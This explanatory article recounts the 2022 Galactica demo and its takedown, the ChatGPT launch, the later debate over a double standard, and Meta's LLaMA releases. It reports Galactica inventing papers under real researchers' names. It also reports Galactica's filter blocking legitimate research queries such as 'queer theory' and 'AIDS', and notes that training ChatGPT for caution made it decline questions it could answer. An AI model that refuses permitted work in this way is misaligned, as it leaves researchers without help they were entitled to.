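# Galactica and ChatGPT: later assessments of the Galactica takedown and of responsible release

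## November 2022: the Galactica demo and the launch of ChatGPT

Galactica is a language model for science that Meta released on 15 November 2022. Anyone could try it on a public web page until 17 November, when Meta took the page down after scientists found that it produced convincing but false scientific text. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot for general use. It also produced convincing but false text, yet more than a million people tried it within days, and it stayed online. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later objected to the unequal reception of the two systems, and people who built Galactica admitted mistakes in its launch.

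### Language models, hallucination and weights

A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next token, a short word or part of a longer one. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text, and predicting the next. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* (JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Wikipedia editors' newspaper *The Signpost*, gives the example of a user who types the start of a sentence about why Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada. The model will supply the reasons, and nothing in the procedure checks whether there was an invasion. Output that reads as fact but is false or made up is called hallucination. In scientific writing, the typical case is a reference to a paper that does not exist.

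A language model fresh from this training is called a base model. It continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. A common way to train it further is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several of the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer.

Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. Visitors to a demo can only use the model through a web page, while the model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can switch the page off at any time. Switching it off doesn't affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

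### What Meta built and what it promised

Meta's AI division built Galactica with Papers with Code, a Meta-affiliated website that pairs machine-learning papers with their code. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) begins with the problem of information overload. In May 2022, researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone. Search engines point to this literature but do not organise it, so people still have to write the review articles and encyclopedia entries. The team argued that a language model could write these itself and might also find connections between papers that no reader had noticed. They hoped it would become the next interface between people and scientific knowledge.

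The team trained five versions of Galactica, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The training text came to 106 billion tokens, 83% of it from 48 million papers. Code, reference works and scientific databases supplied most of the rest, and general web pages made up about 1%. Other developers used huge scrapes of the web, but the team relied on the quality of a small, carefully chosen body of text, which it ran through the models a little over four times. This approach worked well on several tests. The largest model gave the right formula for 68.2% of 434 named equations, compared with 49.0% for a recent version of GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model at the time.

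In Galactica's training text, every citation appeared as the cited paper's title and an author's name, set between two special markers. The model suggested a reference by writing a title token by token, as it wrote everything else. It could therefore write a title that belonged to no paper, whereas a search engine can only return papers in its index. Taylor and colleagues knew this. They had also tried identification codes in place of titles, and found titles more accurate but, in the smaller models, more prone to hallucination.

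The largest Galactica model named the right paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts and 69.1% of 110 concepts from other fields. Given 1,869 passages from real papers, each cut off just before a citation, it named the cited work 36.6% of the time. The best of three search systems scored 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2% on the same tests, so this was a real advance. But on the last test, the closest to a researcher's actual use, the model still missed nearly two times in three. Some of those misses were presumably other sensible papers. Because a real but different paper and an invented one both count as errors, these figures do not show how often the model invented papers.

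The largest Galactica model scored 26% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. OPT, an earlier general model from Meta, scored 21%. Taylor and colleagues still called Galactica's score low and concluded that bad training text could not be the only cause of the false answers. Their suggestions for future work included a verification layer to assure users that the output is correct, which they considered critical for any production use of language models. They also made a strong case for later work on letting models look things up in documents.

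They also did not train the model further after the base training. They had mixed 358 million tokens of sample tasks, mostly questions with answers, into the training text so that the model would be useful straight away for tasks such as summarizing. They recommended training on instructions as a likely next step. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, later described the launch as the release of a "base model without checks", in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) preserved on his blog.

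The promotion included little of this caution. Visitors to the website could ask for literature reviews, wiki articles, lecture notes and answers to questions, according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Meta presented the model there as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe". Announcing the model on Twitter, Papers with Code said it could summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems, generate wiki articles, write scientific code and annotate molecules and proteins.

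*Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*, published by AI Business, reports that the demo displayed the line "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." under every output. The website carried a further notice, but JPxG and colleagues found it at the bottom of a long text praising the model. Anyone who used the demo would almost certainly have seen the warning under the outputs, but it is less clear whether it outweighed the rest of the page.

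### Three days of tests

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, asked Galactica about things he knew. When he asked about his own field, estimating realistic 3D avatars of clothed people from a single image or video, the model produced a non-existent paper and code repository under the name of Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta's Reality Labs. In response to another request, it generated the abstract of a non-existent paper under the name of Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. AI Business quotes Black as saying that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He expected the two men to be cited for papers they never wrote, and other authors to copy those citations.

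Other people who used the demo more or less as Meta intended had similar results. Two researchers writing in The Conversation asked it to explain technical concepts from their own fields. It used the right buzzwords but got details wrong, such as by confusing related but different algorithms. They concluded that the tool is no use for explaining if only an expert can tell that an explanation is wrong. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that 85% of a generated wiki article about him was false. JPxG and colleagues requested an article about *The Signpost*, their online newspaper, and got a fluent one that wrongly described it as having started in print.

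Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, instead asked Galactica for text that no honest scientist would want. It generated research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, which recommended the glass as a source of "dietary silicon", and wiki entries on the benefits of suicide. The glass papers were plausible because dietary silicon is a real subject of research. As in the example of Nixon and Canada, the request contained a false premise and the model continued from it.

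LeCun's complaint about "casually misusing" the demo fits Greene's prompts reasonably well, but not Black's. Black asked ordinary questions about his own subject, and Galactica made up papers in its answers.

The demo also refused some legitimate requests. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, found that the queries "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" all returned nothing. Vice attributed this to automated filters. If so, Meta's filters blocked the names of whole fields of research but not the text about crushed glass.

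These tests don't give an error rate, because people posted the examples that struck them rather than drawing a sample. Ars Technica also mentions users who found the demo promising and useful. But the failures are the kind one would expect from the team's own citation scores, and people asking about different subjects found them quickly.

Critics also made predictions, above all that fakes would flood the scientific literature. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected on principle that a language model has access only to the distribution of words in its training text, not to truth. The Decoder was less convinced that stopping Galactica would help. On 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT appeared, it pointed out that researchers might turn to general language models for the same work, which might be even less accurate.

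Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, two days after the launch, though most accounts count this as three days. In a statement issued through Papers with Code, the company thanked the community for its feedback and described the demo as paused "for now". LeCun wrote on Twitter, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also defended the project at more length, saying it was a demo, not a finished product, and comparing it to a car's driving assistant, which helps the driver but does not replace them.

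The model stayed public. In its statement, Meta offered it to researchers who wanted to study it or reproduce the results, and the Papers with Code code page listed all five sizes, with a one-line command to install the software. The withdrawal therefore stopped people from using the web demo, but anyone with some programming skill and a suitable computer could still run the model.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It claimed no particular field of expertise for the model. It stressed the conversational format, which it said allowed ChatGPT to answer follow-up questions, admit its mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests.

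OpenAI built ChatGPT by training a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its original training in early 2022, to hold conversations. Human trainers first wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers by estimating how much the trainers would like them. It then adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher, and repeated the process several times.

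One example in the post shows the intended change. OpenAI asked both ChatGPT and InstructGPT, a sibling model trained to follow single instructions, to tell it about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited Columbus was to be there. ChatGPT answered that he died in 1506 and could not have come, then offered to imagine the visit. OpenAI chose this example itself, and the post doesn't report how often ChatGPT caught false premises.

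OpenAI put hallucination first in its list of limitations, though it did not use the word: ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It gave three reasons this was hard to fix. First, reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Second, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Third, the sample dialogues misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what information the model has, but the trainers wrote answers from their own knowledge. A model that lacks a fact the trainer used is then trained to state things it has no basis for.

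OpenAI's post also listed other limitations. ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. It was wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It guessed at the meaning of unclear questions when it should have asked, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, but expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. The company asked users to report bad outputs and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for its services. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, includes a screenshot showing that the product itself also listed limitations, next to examples and capabilities.

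One early ChatGPT user was a Jewish reporter for VentureBeat who had been dismayed by the antisemitic text from Meta's Galactica demo. The reporter asked ChatGPT whether it knew any antisemitic jokes and was happy to find some safeguards in place.

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within a few days, according to an article that Communications of the ACM republished from Marcus's newsletter. Marcus had heard that the team at OpenAI was quite surprised. He was as critical of ChatGPT as he had been of Galactica, insisting that it was not particularly more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3 and made all the same kinds of mistakes.

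### The two launches side by side

Both companies called their release an experiment and warned that the output could be false, but their records differed. In August 2022, Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot that made offensive and untrue statements, as Vice noted. That year it had also dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, whose task was to address potential harms from the company's products. Greene brought up the Cambridge Analytica scandal and political misinformation on Facebook. OpenAI had a reputation for being more careful, at least compared with Meta. It had opened GPT-3 to users in stages, and The Conversation called the company "more conscientious (though still imperfect)".

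| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Meta, with Papers with Code | OpenAI |
| Training after the base model | None; sample tasks were part of the base training | Imitation of sample dialogues, then RLHF |
| Promise | A new interface to scientific knowledge that writes reviews, wiki articles and code | A conversational system that answers follow-up questions and challenges false premises |
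| Warnings | A line under every output, a notice low on the website, limitations in the paper | Limitations in the launch post and in the product |
| Interface | A text box that returned a document or an answer | A conversation |
| Intended users | Researchers, though the demo was open to anyone | Anyone willing to try it and send feedback |
| Access to weights | Free download of all five sizes, also after the withdrawal | None |

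## 2023: the complaint of a double standard and the restricted release of LLaMA

In January 2023, LeCun began to argue in public that people overrated ChatGPT and had treated Galactica unfairly. In February, Meta released its next language model, LLaMA, only to researchers who filled in an application form. LeCun said the form was a response to what had happened to Galactica.

### LeCun's complaint

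LeCun made his best-known remarks on Zoom to a small group of journalists and executives, and ZDNet reported them in *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* (2023). He called ChatGPT "well put together" and "nicely done", but said its underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative". Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and LeCun said that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar technology. He said with a laugh that Google and Meta offered nothing like ChatGPT because both had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up".

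Marcus, usually an opponent of LeCun, had given much the same explanation for Amazon's caution with its voice assistant Alexa. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* quotes his guess that insults, lies or bad advice from a language model could damage Amazon's brand and get the company sued.

But in 2022 Meta had released two systems that made things up, BlenderBot and Galactica. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*, a Fortune newsletter, recalled the bad press for both. He thought it was no coincidence that Meta had since said little about adding such technology to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. On this reading, Meta knew it had a lot to lose because the two releases had already hurt its reputation.

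After the Zoom event, LeCun went further on Twitter, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*. He said he was correcting the public's perception of ChatGPT, not criticising OpenAI. He also said that Galactica produced less false information than ChatGPT, and blamed Galactica's reception on "knee-jerk prophecies of impending doom, fueled by anti-Meta prejudice". He argued that established companies had more to lose than "cash-hungry startups", and that if ChatGPT was now better than Galactica, it was because OpenAI had spent two months collecting feedback from millions of users and paying cheap labour to label it.

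His claim about false information may be true, but the tests in the Galactica paper can't confirm it, because the team could only compare Galactica with older models. The remark about feedback also concedes that OpenAI could learn from ChatGPT's failures by keeping it online, a chance Meta gave up after two days.

LeCun had described his grievance in more detail soon after the withdrawal, in comments on a blog post by Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University. The post, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, mocked him for blaming outsiders for Meta's own decision. LeCun replied that the Galactica team had made the decision themselves because the reaction distressed them, and that neither managers nor the PR department had been involved. He found some of the criticism informative, but he objected to predictions of a flood of scientific misinformation,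 which he thought overestimated the risk and undervalued the benefits, and to accusations that his colleagues were unethical or meant harm. He added that most of the critics had never tried the model. He compared people who asked it for the benefits of eating crushed glass and then declared that it would ruin society to someone who wants to ban kitchen knives because they can stab people.

Gelman answered that if Meta wanted the public to find weaknesses, those prompts were a legitimate way to do it. He also noticed that LeCun's description of the model had changed. In the comments, LeCun called Galactica a "super predictive keyboard" that helped scientists with what they were about to type. On the day of the launch, he had tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

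Marcus later suggested a less flattering motive for LeCun's change of tone. He wrote in his newsletter that LeCun was still promoting Meta's language models as "amazing work" in November 2022, and turned sharply against such models only after Galactica failed and ChatGPT "ate his lunch". Rivalry may well explain the timing of LeCun's complaint, but it doesn't make the complaint wrong. The charge of a double standard depends on whether critics went easier on ChatGPT for the same flaws, and whether any difference in how people treated the two companies was unjustified.

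### What critics said about ChatGPT

Marcus was just as critical of ChatGPT. His December 2022 article in Scientific American, *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, gave the example of an instant essay on adding wood chips to breakfast cereal. It also described how Shawn Oakley, an independent researcher, asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation. ChatGPT cited a study in the Journal of the American Medical Association that had supposedly found that the COVID-19 vaccine worked in only about 2 out of 100 people. It had invented both the study and the figure. Marcus wanted social media companies and search engines to remove misleading generated text, and thought that governments might have to make the mass production of misinformation legally actionable. He compared the executives of both Meta and OpenAI to the owners of Jurassic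 Park.

LeCun later complained that people had said Galactica would "destroy the fabric of society", but the best-documented use of similar words is about other systems. Marcus (2022), in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, wrote on 12 December that systems such as ChatGPT and the image generators Dall-E 2 and Lensa "pose a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". Someone on Twitter may have said the same of Galactica in November.

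Black is a less useful case because he does not seem to have published a similar test of ChatGPT in its first weeks, so one can't say whether he held it to the same standard. The Decoder reported that he had called Galactica an interesting research project but dangerous, and had warned that its text "will slip into real scientific submissions". That warning would apply to any model that writes plausible science. Other critics dealt with both systems at once. The essay *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap*, written for WIRED and summarised by the Mozilla Foundation, attributed the failures of such models to their builders' choices and called for the builders to be held accountable in both cases.

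Several institutions did more than criticize ChatGPT. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT within days of its launch. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' reason, that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". They had received a flood of answers that looked convincing but were often wrong. Scientists had objected to Galactica's output for the same reason. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) keeps the ban and extends it to all generative AI, even when users only want a model to reword answers they wrote themselves.

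In January 2023 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, prohibited papers containing text generated by a model "such as ChatGPT", unless authors presented the text as part of an experiment. In ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* (2023), the organisers explained that authors could still use a model to polish their own writing, and that they would investigate only papers that somebody had flagged. This is weaker evidence than Stack Overflow's ban, because the organisers did not give made-up facts as their reason. They worried mainly about plagiarism and about who owns generated text, and said they had had less than two months to think about ChatGPT.

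The organisers of the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, ACL (2023), named "chatGPT and Galactica" as examples of a new generation of models presented as able to supply content as well as wording. They did not ban either, but they required authors to disclose how they had used such tools and held them responsible for reading the papers that a model suggested and for the accuracy of every citation. *The promise and peril of generative AI*, a feature on ChatGPT in research, quotes a January editorial in Nature Machine Intelligence: "The tool cannot be trusted to get facts right or produce reliable references."

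The claim that critics forgave ChatGPT for faults they had condemned in Galactica is mostly wrong, but their criticism of ChatGPT mattered less. Galactica's first users were mostly scientists whom Meta had invited to judge it, and their verdict was nearly all the publicity it got. ChatGPT's critics were a small minority among more than a million users, most of whom enjoyed it. Carpenter thought the public had taken to ChatGPT, despite its faults, because it was well packaged and had reached "a certain threshold of reliability". OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged that keeping ChatGPT truthful remained a serious problem, and the company left it running, whereas at Meta, LeCun quarrelled with the critics and the team took the Galactica demo down.

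Part of LeCun's complaint is still valid despite this. He objected to personal attacks on his colleagues as well as to criticism of the model, and others had also noticed the hostility.

### Whether Meta deserved a stricter standard

One of them was Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI. He published his letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* in November 2022, the week after the withdrawal. He defended a stricter standard for Meta before ChatGPT came out, so he can't have devised the argument to excuse OpenAI.

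Ng supported the Galactica researchers, praised them for responding quickly and asked for "less vitriol" towards people who were trying to do their best. But he would have preferred Meta to release the demo only after a more thorough assessment of its benefits and harms, perhaps through trials with limited access. He thought a lesser-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway. His example was Stability AI, which had faced little criticism after releasing Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, with few safeguards.

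Ng did not think this was necessarily unfair. Meta's focus on keeping users engaged had contributed to polarization and the spread of disinformation, and he thought a company's record should count. Big companies can also use their resources to put a new product in front of many people, so if the product is harmful, it will do more harm.

LeCun's side has a strong reply to the argument about reach. Meta never built Galactica into Facebook, and Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, later described the launch to VentureBeat (2023) as "low-key". ChatGPT had a huge audience almost at once, so anyone who wants stricter standards for systems with a large audience should have applied them to OpenAI from the first week of December 2022. One could answer that in November nobody knew how popular ChatGPT would be, whereas everybody knew how widely Meta could promote a product. That is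 a fair defence of the people who criticised Galactica at the time, but it doesn't justify going easier on ChatGPT afterwards.

The argument from Meta's record is better, though not perfect. Facebook's reputation came from decisions about a social network, and eight people had built Galactica, according to a comment by Taylor that Willison preserved. It seems harsh to make them answer for political misinformation on Facebook. But BlenderBot was also a Meta language model, and it had embarrassed the company only three months earlier, which gave people a reason to expect more testing of Galactica.

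The Stable Diffusion example could also support LeCun's argument. Ng himself judged that the program had so far led to great creativity and little harm. If so, a release with few safeguards can go well, and the people who predicted disaster for Galactica may have overestimated the danger, as LeCun said. But a few months of experience with an image generator is weak evidence about the risk of fake scientific papers.

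Ng's argument justifies closer scrutiny of Meta but, as he said himself, not insults. It doesn't excuse OpenAI either. He advised against "move fast and break things" for any product that could do significant harm, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the general public on the day it announced the chatbot.

### LLaMA and the application form

In private, LeCun took ChatGPT more seriously than his public remarks suggested. *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever*, a New York Times investigation (2023), describes a conversation he had with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, around the time of the Zoom event. While they waited in line for lunch, LeCun told Zuckerberg that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and warned that sites like Facebook and Instagram could become extinct.

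Meta researchers in Paris already had a nearly finished model called Genesis and wanted to release it openly, but the company's legal and policy teams resisted. They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation after the 2016 election, and said that Meta would be blamed if people misused the model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open release could attract regulators. Meta's lawyers were making a version of Ng's argument about the company's record. Zuckerberg decided in late January to move fast, and Meta renamed the model LLaMA, for Large Language Model Meta AI.

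Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens, about thirteen times as much text as the Galactica team had collected. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. LLaMA was a base model like Galactica, but Meta introduced it very differently, with no public demo and no promise that it would write papers. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta presented it as a tool for studying language models and said that, like others, it could produce bias, toxic comments and hallucinations.

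LLaMA's release was gated, meaning that Meta gave the weights only to applicants it approved. Meta said it would consider applications case by case from academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. When someone asked LeCun why researchers had to fill in a form, he answered, in a reply that VentureBeat preserved, that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face".

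LeCun also announced that Meta was releasing all the models to the research community "under a GPL v3 license". The GPL is an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, share and sell software, provided they pass on the same rights. Meta did publish the code for running LLaMA under the GPL, but not the weights, without which the code is of little use. Applicants for the weights had to accept a separate *LLaMA License Agreement*, which Meta's announcement described as noncommercial.

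His explanation of the form of the release is plausible, since he was closely involved and gave it at the time. But it was also a jab at Galactica's critics and is probably incomplete. Meta's announcement does not mention Galactica and gives "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" as the reason for the restrictions. The New York Times traces the lawyers' worries to Facebook's troubles after 2016. Meta had also restricted an earlier language model, OPT. When it announced OPT in May 2022, it likewise offered the largest version only to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. Galactica looks more like the exception, and Meta returned to its earlier practice with LLaMA.

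### The leak

The restrictions lasted about a week. Meta had given LLaMA to some 4,000 researchers and soon had over 100,000 requests for access, according to The New York Times. Then somebody posted a link to the full package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and Meta filed takedown requests. If the GPL had covered the weights, as LeCun's tweet implied it did, people would have been free to pass them on.

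Researchers at Stanford University showed that LLaMA could easily generate racist material. On 6 June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta's approach was risky and open to abuse, and compared it unfavourably with ChatGPT. There was a real difference between the two, although the comparison looks like the double standard again. OpenAI could still change ChatGPT's safeguards or cut off a user, but Meta could do neither once LLaMA's weights were on 4chan.

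The LLaMA leak was in one respect more serious than the Galactica demo, since it put a stronger model permanently beyond Meta's control. Yet Meta did not retreat this time. In May, LeCun told The New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one", a remark also reported in VentureBeat's *Meta and Google news adds fuel to the open source AI fire*. Rivals such as Google called the approach dangerous, according to the NZ Herald's republication of the interview.

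### Llama 2 and Meta's motives

*Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reported that on 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for "research and commercial use". Businesses could now build products on the weights, which the licence for the first LLaMA had ruled out. Meta also published a responsible use guide advising developers on how to build products safely.

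The guide shows Galactica's influence on the new release most clearly. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica had come out without one, "which we've learned to do", and that Meta had applied the lessons of the episode to its next generation of models. She was speaking for the company a year after the event, and companies naturally say they have learned from their failures, but her account fits what Meta changed. It stopped presenting a raw model as a finished helper for scientists and began telling developers what they had to do before offering one to the public.

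The hostile reception of Galactica can't explain why Meta opened its models further in July. If it had been decisive, one would expect Meta to have added restrictions after the leak. Competition explains this better. On the day of the first LLaMA release, *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race with a new offering* (Wagner and Bass, 2023) presented it as Meta's answer to ChatGPT. LeCun had long argued that outside developers would improve an open model faster than Meta could alone, and The New York Times describes this as a way for the company to catch up. *Are Open AI Models Safe?* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023) cites the newspaper's earlier report that Zuckerberg saw sharing the models as a way to spread Meta's influence. *Why Meta opened up* (GZERO Media, 2024) adds that openness helps Meta recruit academics, who are used to publishing their work.

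The terms of Llama 2 support the same conclusion. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. The clause did nothing to prevent hallucination or misuse, since both could still occur in the products of a company with a million users.

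## 2023–2024: what the people behind Galactica said went wrong

From September 2023, some of the people behind Galactica gave their accounts of the launch. All of them admitted that Meta had presented the model badly, but they disagreed about whether a better model would have been better received. The paper's first author blamed a setting in the demo for the invented references.

### Taylor's account of the launch

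In a November 2023 comment that Willison (2023) preserved, Ross Taylor wrote that the team of eight was about a tenth the size of other language-model teams at the time. He said they were overstretched and "lost situational awareness", so they released a base model without checks. They had known what critics might say, he wrote, but overlooked the obvious under the workload.

The team had wanted to learn what scientists would ask a language model, and could have used their questions for RLHF and for instruction tuning, which is further training on sample requests with good answers. OpenAI collected the same kind of material from ChatGPT's users, as LeCun later complained. Taylor's team trusted that people would accept a base model, "warts and all", because the demo carried four disclaimers about hallucination. He called this a free goal for journalists, who asked about things outside the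 model's domain, but added that the team should have known better. His point about out-of-domain questions, like LeCun's complaint about misuse, fits the prompts about crushed glass but not Michael Black's questions, which were the kind the team had hoped to collect.

In 2024 Taylor spoke at more length to the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. This time the launch sounded more like a gamble. Language models were not a priority at Meta in 2022, he said. His team could have waited for OpenAI to move and then followed with an open version, an approach that later worked for LLaMA. But they wanted to be first. OpenAI had perhaps 200 people, and an early demo seemed the fastest way to gather information and catch up. They knew the public might not be ready, especially for a model with Meta's name on it.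 Taylor now thinks they took far too much risk, but also that the criticism was overblown and the launch could have succeeded with better luck.

The two accounts don't quite match, though both may be true, since people can decide to launch early and then have no time to prepare for the reaction. The interview puts more of the responsibility on the team than the comment did, because it suggests the team considered the danger and went ahead, rather than being too busy to notice it. Lambert, who had already called the backlash overblown, didn't press him on this.

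The phrase "without checks" is also not quite accurate, because the demo had a word filter. When Lambert remarked that companies now block certain words in their demos, Taylor replied that his team had done this too and had faced a backlash for it. The filter offended people because it blocked words that are offensive in some contexts but harmless in others. This confirms Vice's guess about why a search for "queer theory" returned nothing.

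### The writing assistant that never opened

Galactica was also supposed to become part of a product. Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers together, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers". An author who needed a citation could ask for one.

In July 2024, Thomas Scialom, another author of the Galactica paper, told the podcast Latent Space that in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch he was working on Galactica Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. Inside Overleaf, a user could tell it to swap two columns in a table, or to find a paper on bias in language models, which it would then add to the bibliography. It was also Meta's first project to collect human judgements for RLHF. Scialom had tested it in Overleaf and said it worked very well, but Meta never opened it to users because of the backlash against Galactica.

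This assistant would probably have suited the model better than the demo did. Its users would have been scientists writing about subjects they knew, and many would have noticed a wrong suggestion. But any invented reference they missed would have gone straight into a manuscript, which was what Black feared. Scialom's account is the only evidence of how well the assistant worked.

In the paper, Taylor and colleagues had already identified one obstacle to such a product, a bias towards famous papers. They compared how often their training text cited the papers that Galactica suggested with how often it cited the correct ones. The smaller models suggested popular papers too often. The bias shrank as the models grew but did not disappear, and the team concluded that even the largest model probably needed some addition before anyone used it in production. Taylor told Lambert that they worried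 about this because of Overleaf, where the tool could have led people to cite much-cited papers even more. The Decoder mentioned both the bias and the modest accuracy of the citations when it covered the launch.

### Temperature and the invented references

Taylor's most specific claim, which he made to Lambert, is that citing worked really well in the model itself but went wrong in the demo because the team had turned the temperature setting up to 0.7. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. People concluded that a language model cannot cite by writing out references, but Taylor thinks they mistook an implementation problem for a flaw in the method.

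In Galactica's training text, one special token opens every reference and another closes it. The model learned that a title such as "Long Short-Term Memory" follows the opening token, so users can prompt it for a reference by adding that token after some text. The model's Hugging Face page gives "The Transformer architecture", followed by the opening token, as a sample prompt.

Taylor and colleagues tested citation in the same way, with prompts such as "In this paper we use ResNet method" followed by the token that opens a citation. The table shows how often models of each size produced the correct citation, alongside the best search system's result.

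| Model | 644 machine-learning concepts | 110 other concepts | 1,869 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Best search system | 30.9% | 17.3% | 8.2% |

Larger models did better on every test, but the gains were shrinking. Going from 30 billion to 120 billion parameters added about seven percentage points on machine-learning concepts, five on passages and less than three on other concepts. A somewhat larger Galactica would still have made many mistakes.

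Temperature matters because a language model doesn't produce a single next token. It gives every possible token a probability, and the program that runs the model has to pick one. If p_i is the probability of option i and T is the temperature, the program picks option i with the probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. A lower temperature favours the likeliest option, and as T approaches zero the program always takes it.

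If three candidate references have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 57%, 28% and 15%. The program then picks a reference other than the most likely one about 43% of the time, which would never happen if it always picked the most likely. Sampling at 0.7 is therefore less random than sampling from the model's own probabilities, so Taylor's "turned up" must mean turned up from a lower setting.

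This variety does little harm in ordinary prose, where a sentence can continue in many good ways, but a reference usually has only a few good answers. The real process is also riskier than the example, since Galactica wrote titles token by token, and one wrong token can turn a real paper's title into one that no paper has. Suppose a title has ten tokens, and at each step the right token has a probability of 95% and a single wrong one has 5%. A temperature of 0.7 raises the 95% to about 98.5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten tokens is wrong is still about 14%.

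Taylor's explanation is therefore sound, but it doesn't excuse much. The team could have used a low temperature between the two citation tokens and 0.7 everywhere else, or looked up each title in an index before showing it. If the fix was that easy, the invented references are a good example of the lack of checks he had admitted to a year earlier.

Taylor's explanation is also incomplete, because the likeliest reference can be wrong too. The paper's tests presumably did not use the temperature setting that Taylor said the team had chosen for the demo, yet the largest model still missed most of the works cited in the passages. Taylor recalled that when the model had no good candidate for a citation, it sometimes cited a general review article, which is at least a real paper. But a model in that position always writes something after the opening token, and the likeliest string of words may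 not be the title of an existing paper. Measuring the effect of temperature would require running the same prompts at both settings and counting the titles that match no paper, and Taylor gave no such count. Temperature is also a poor explanation for whole articles built on a false premise, such as those on eating glass.

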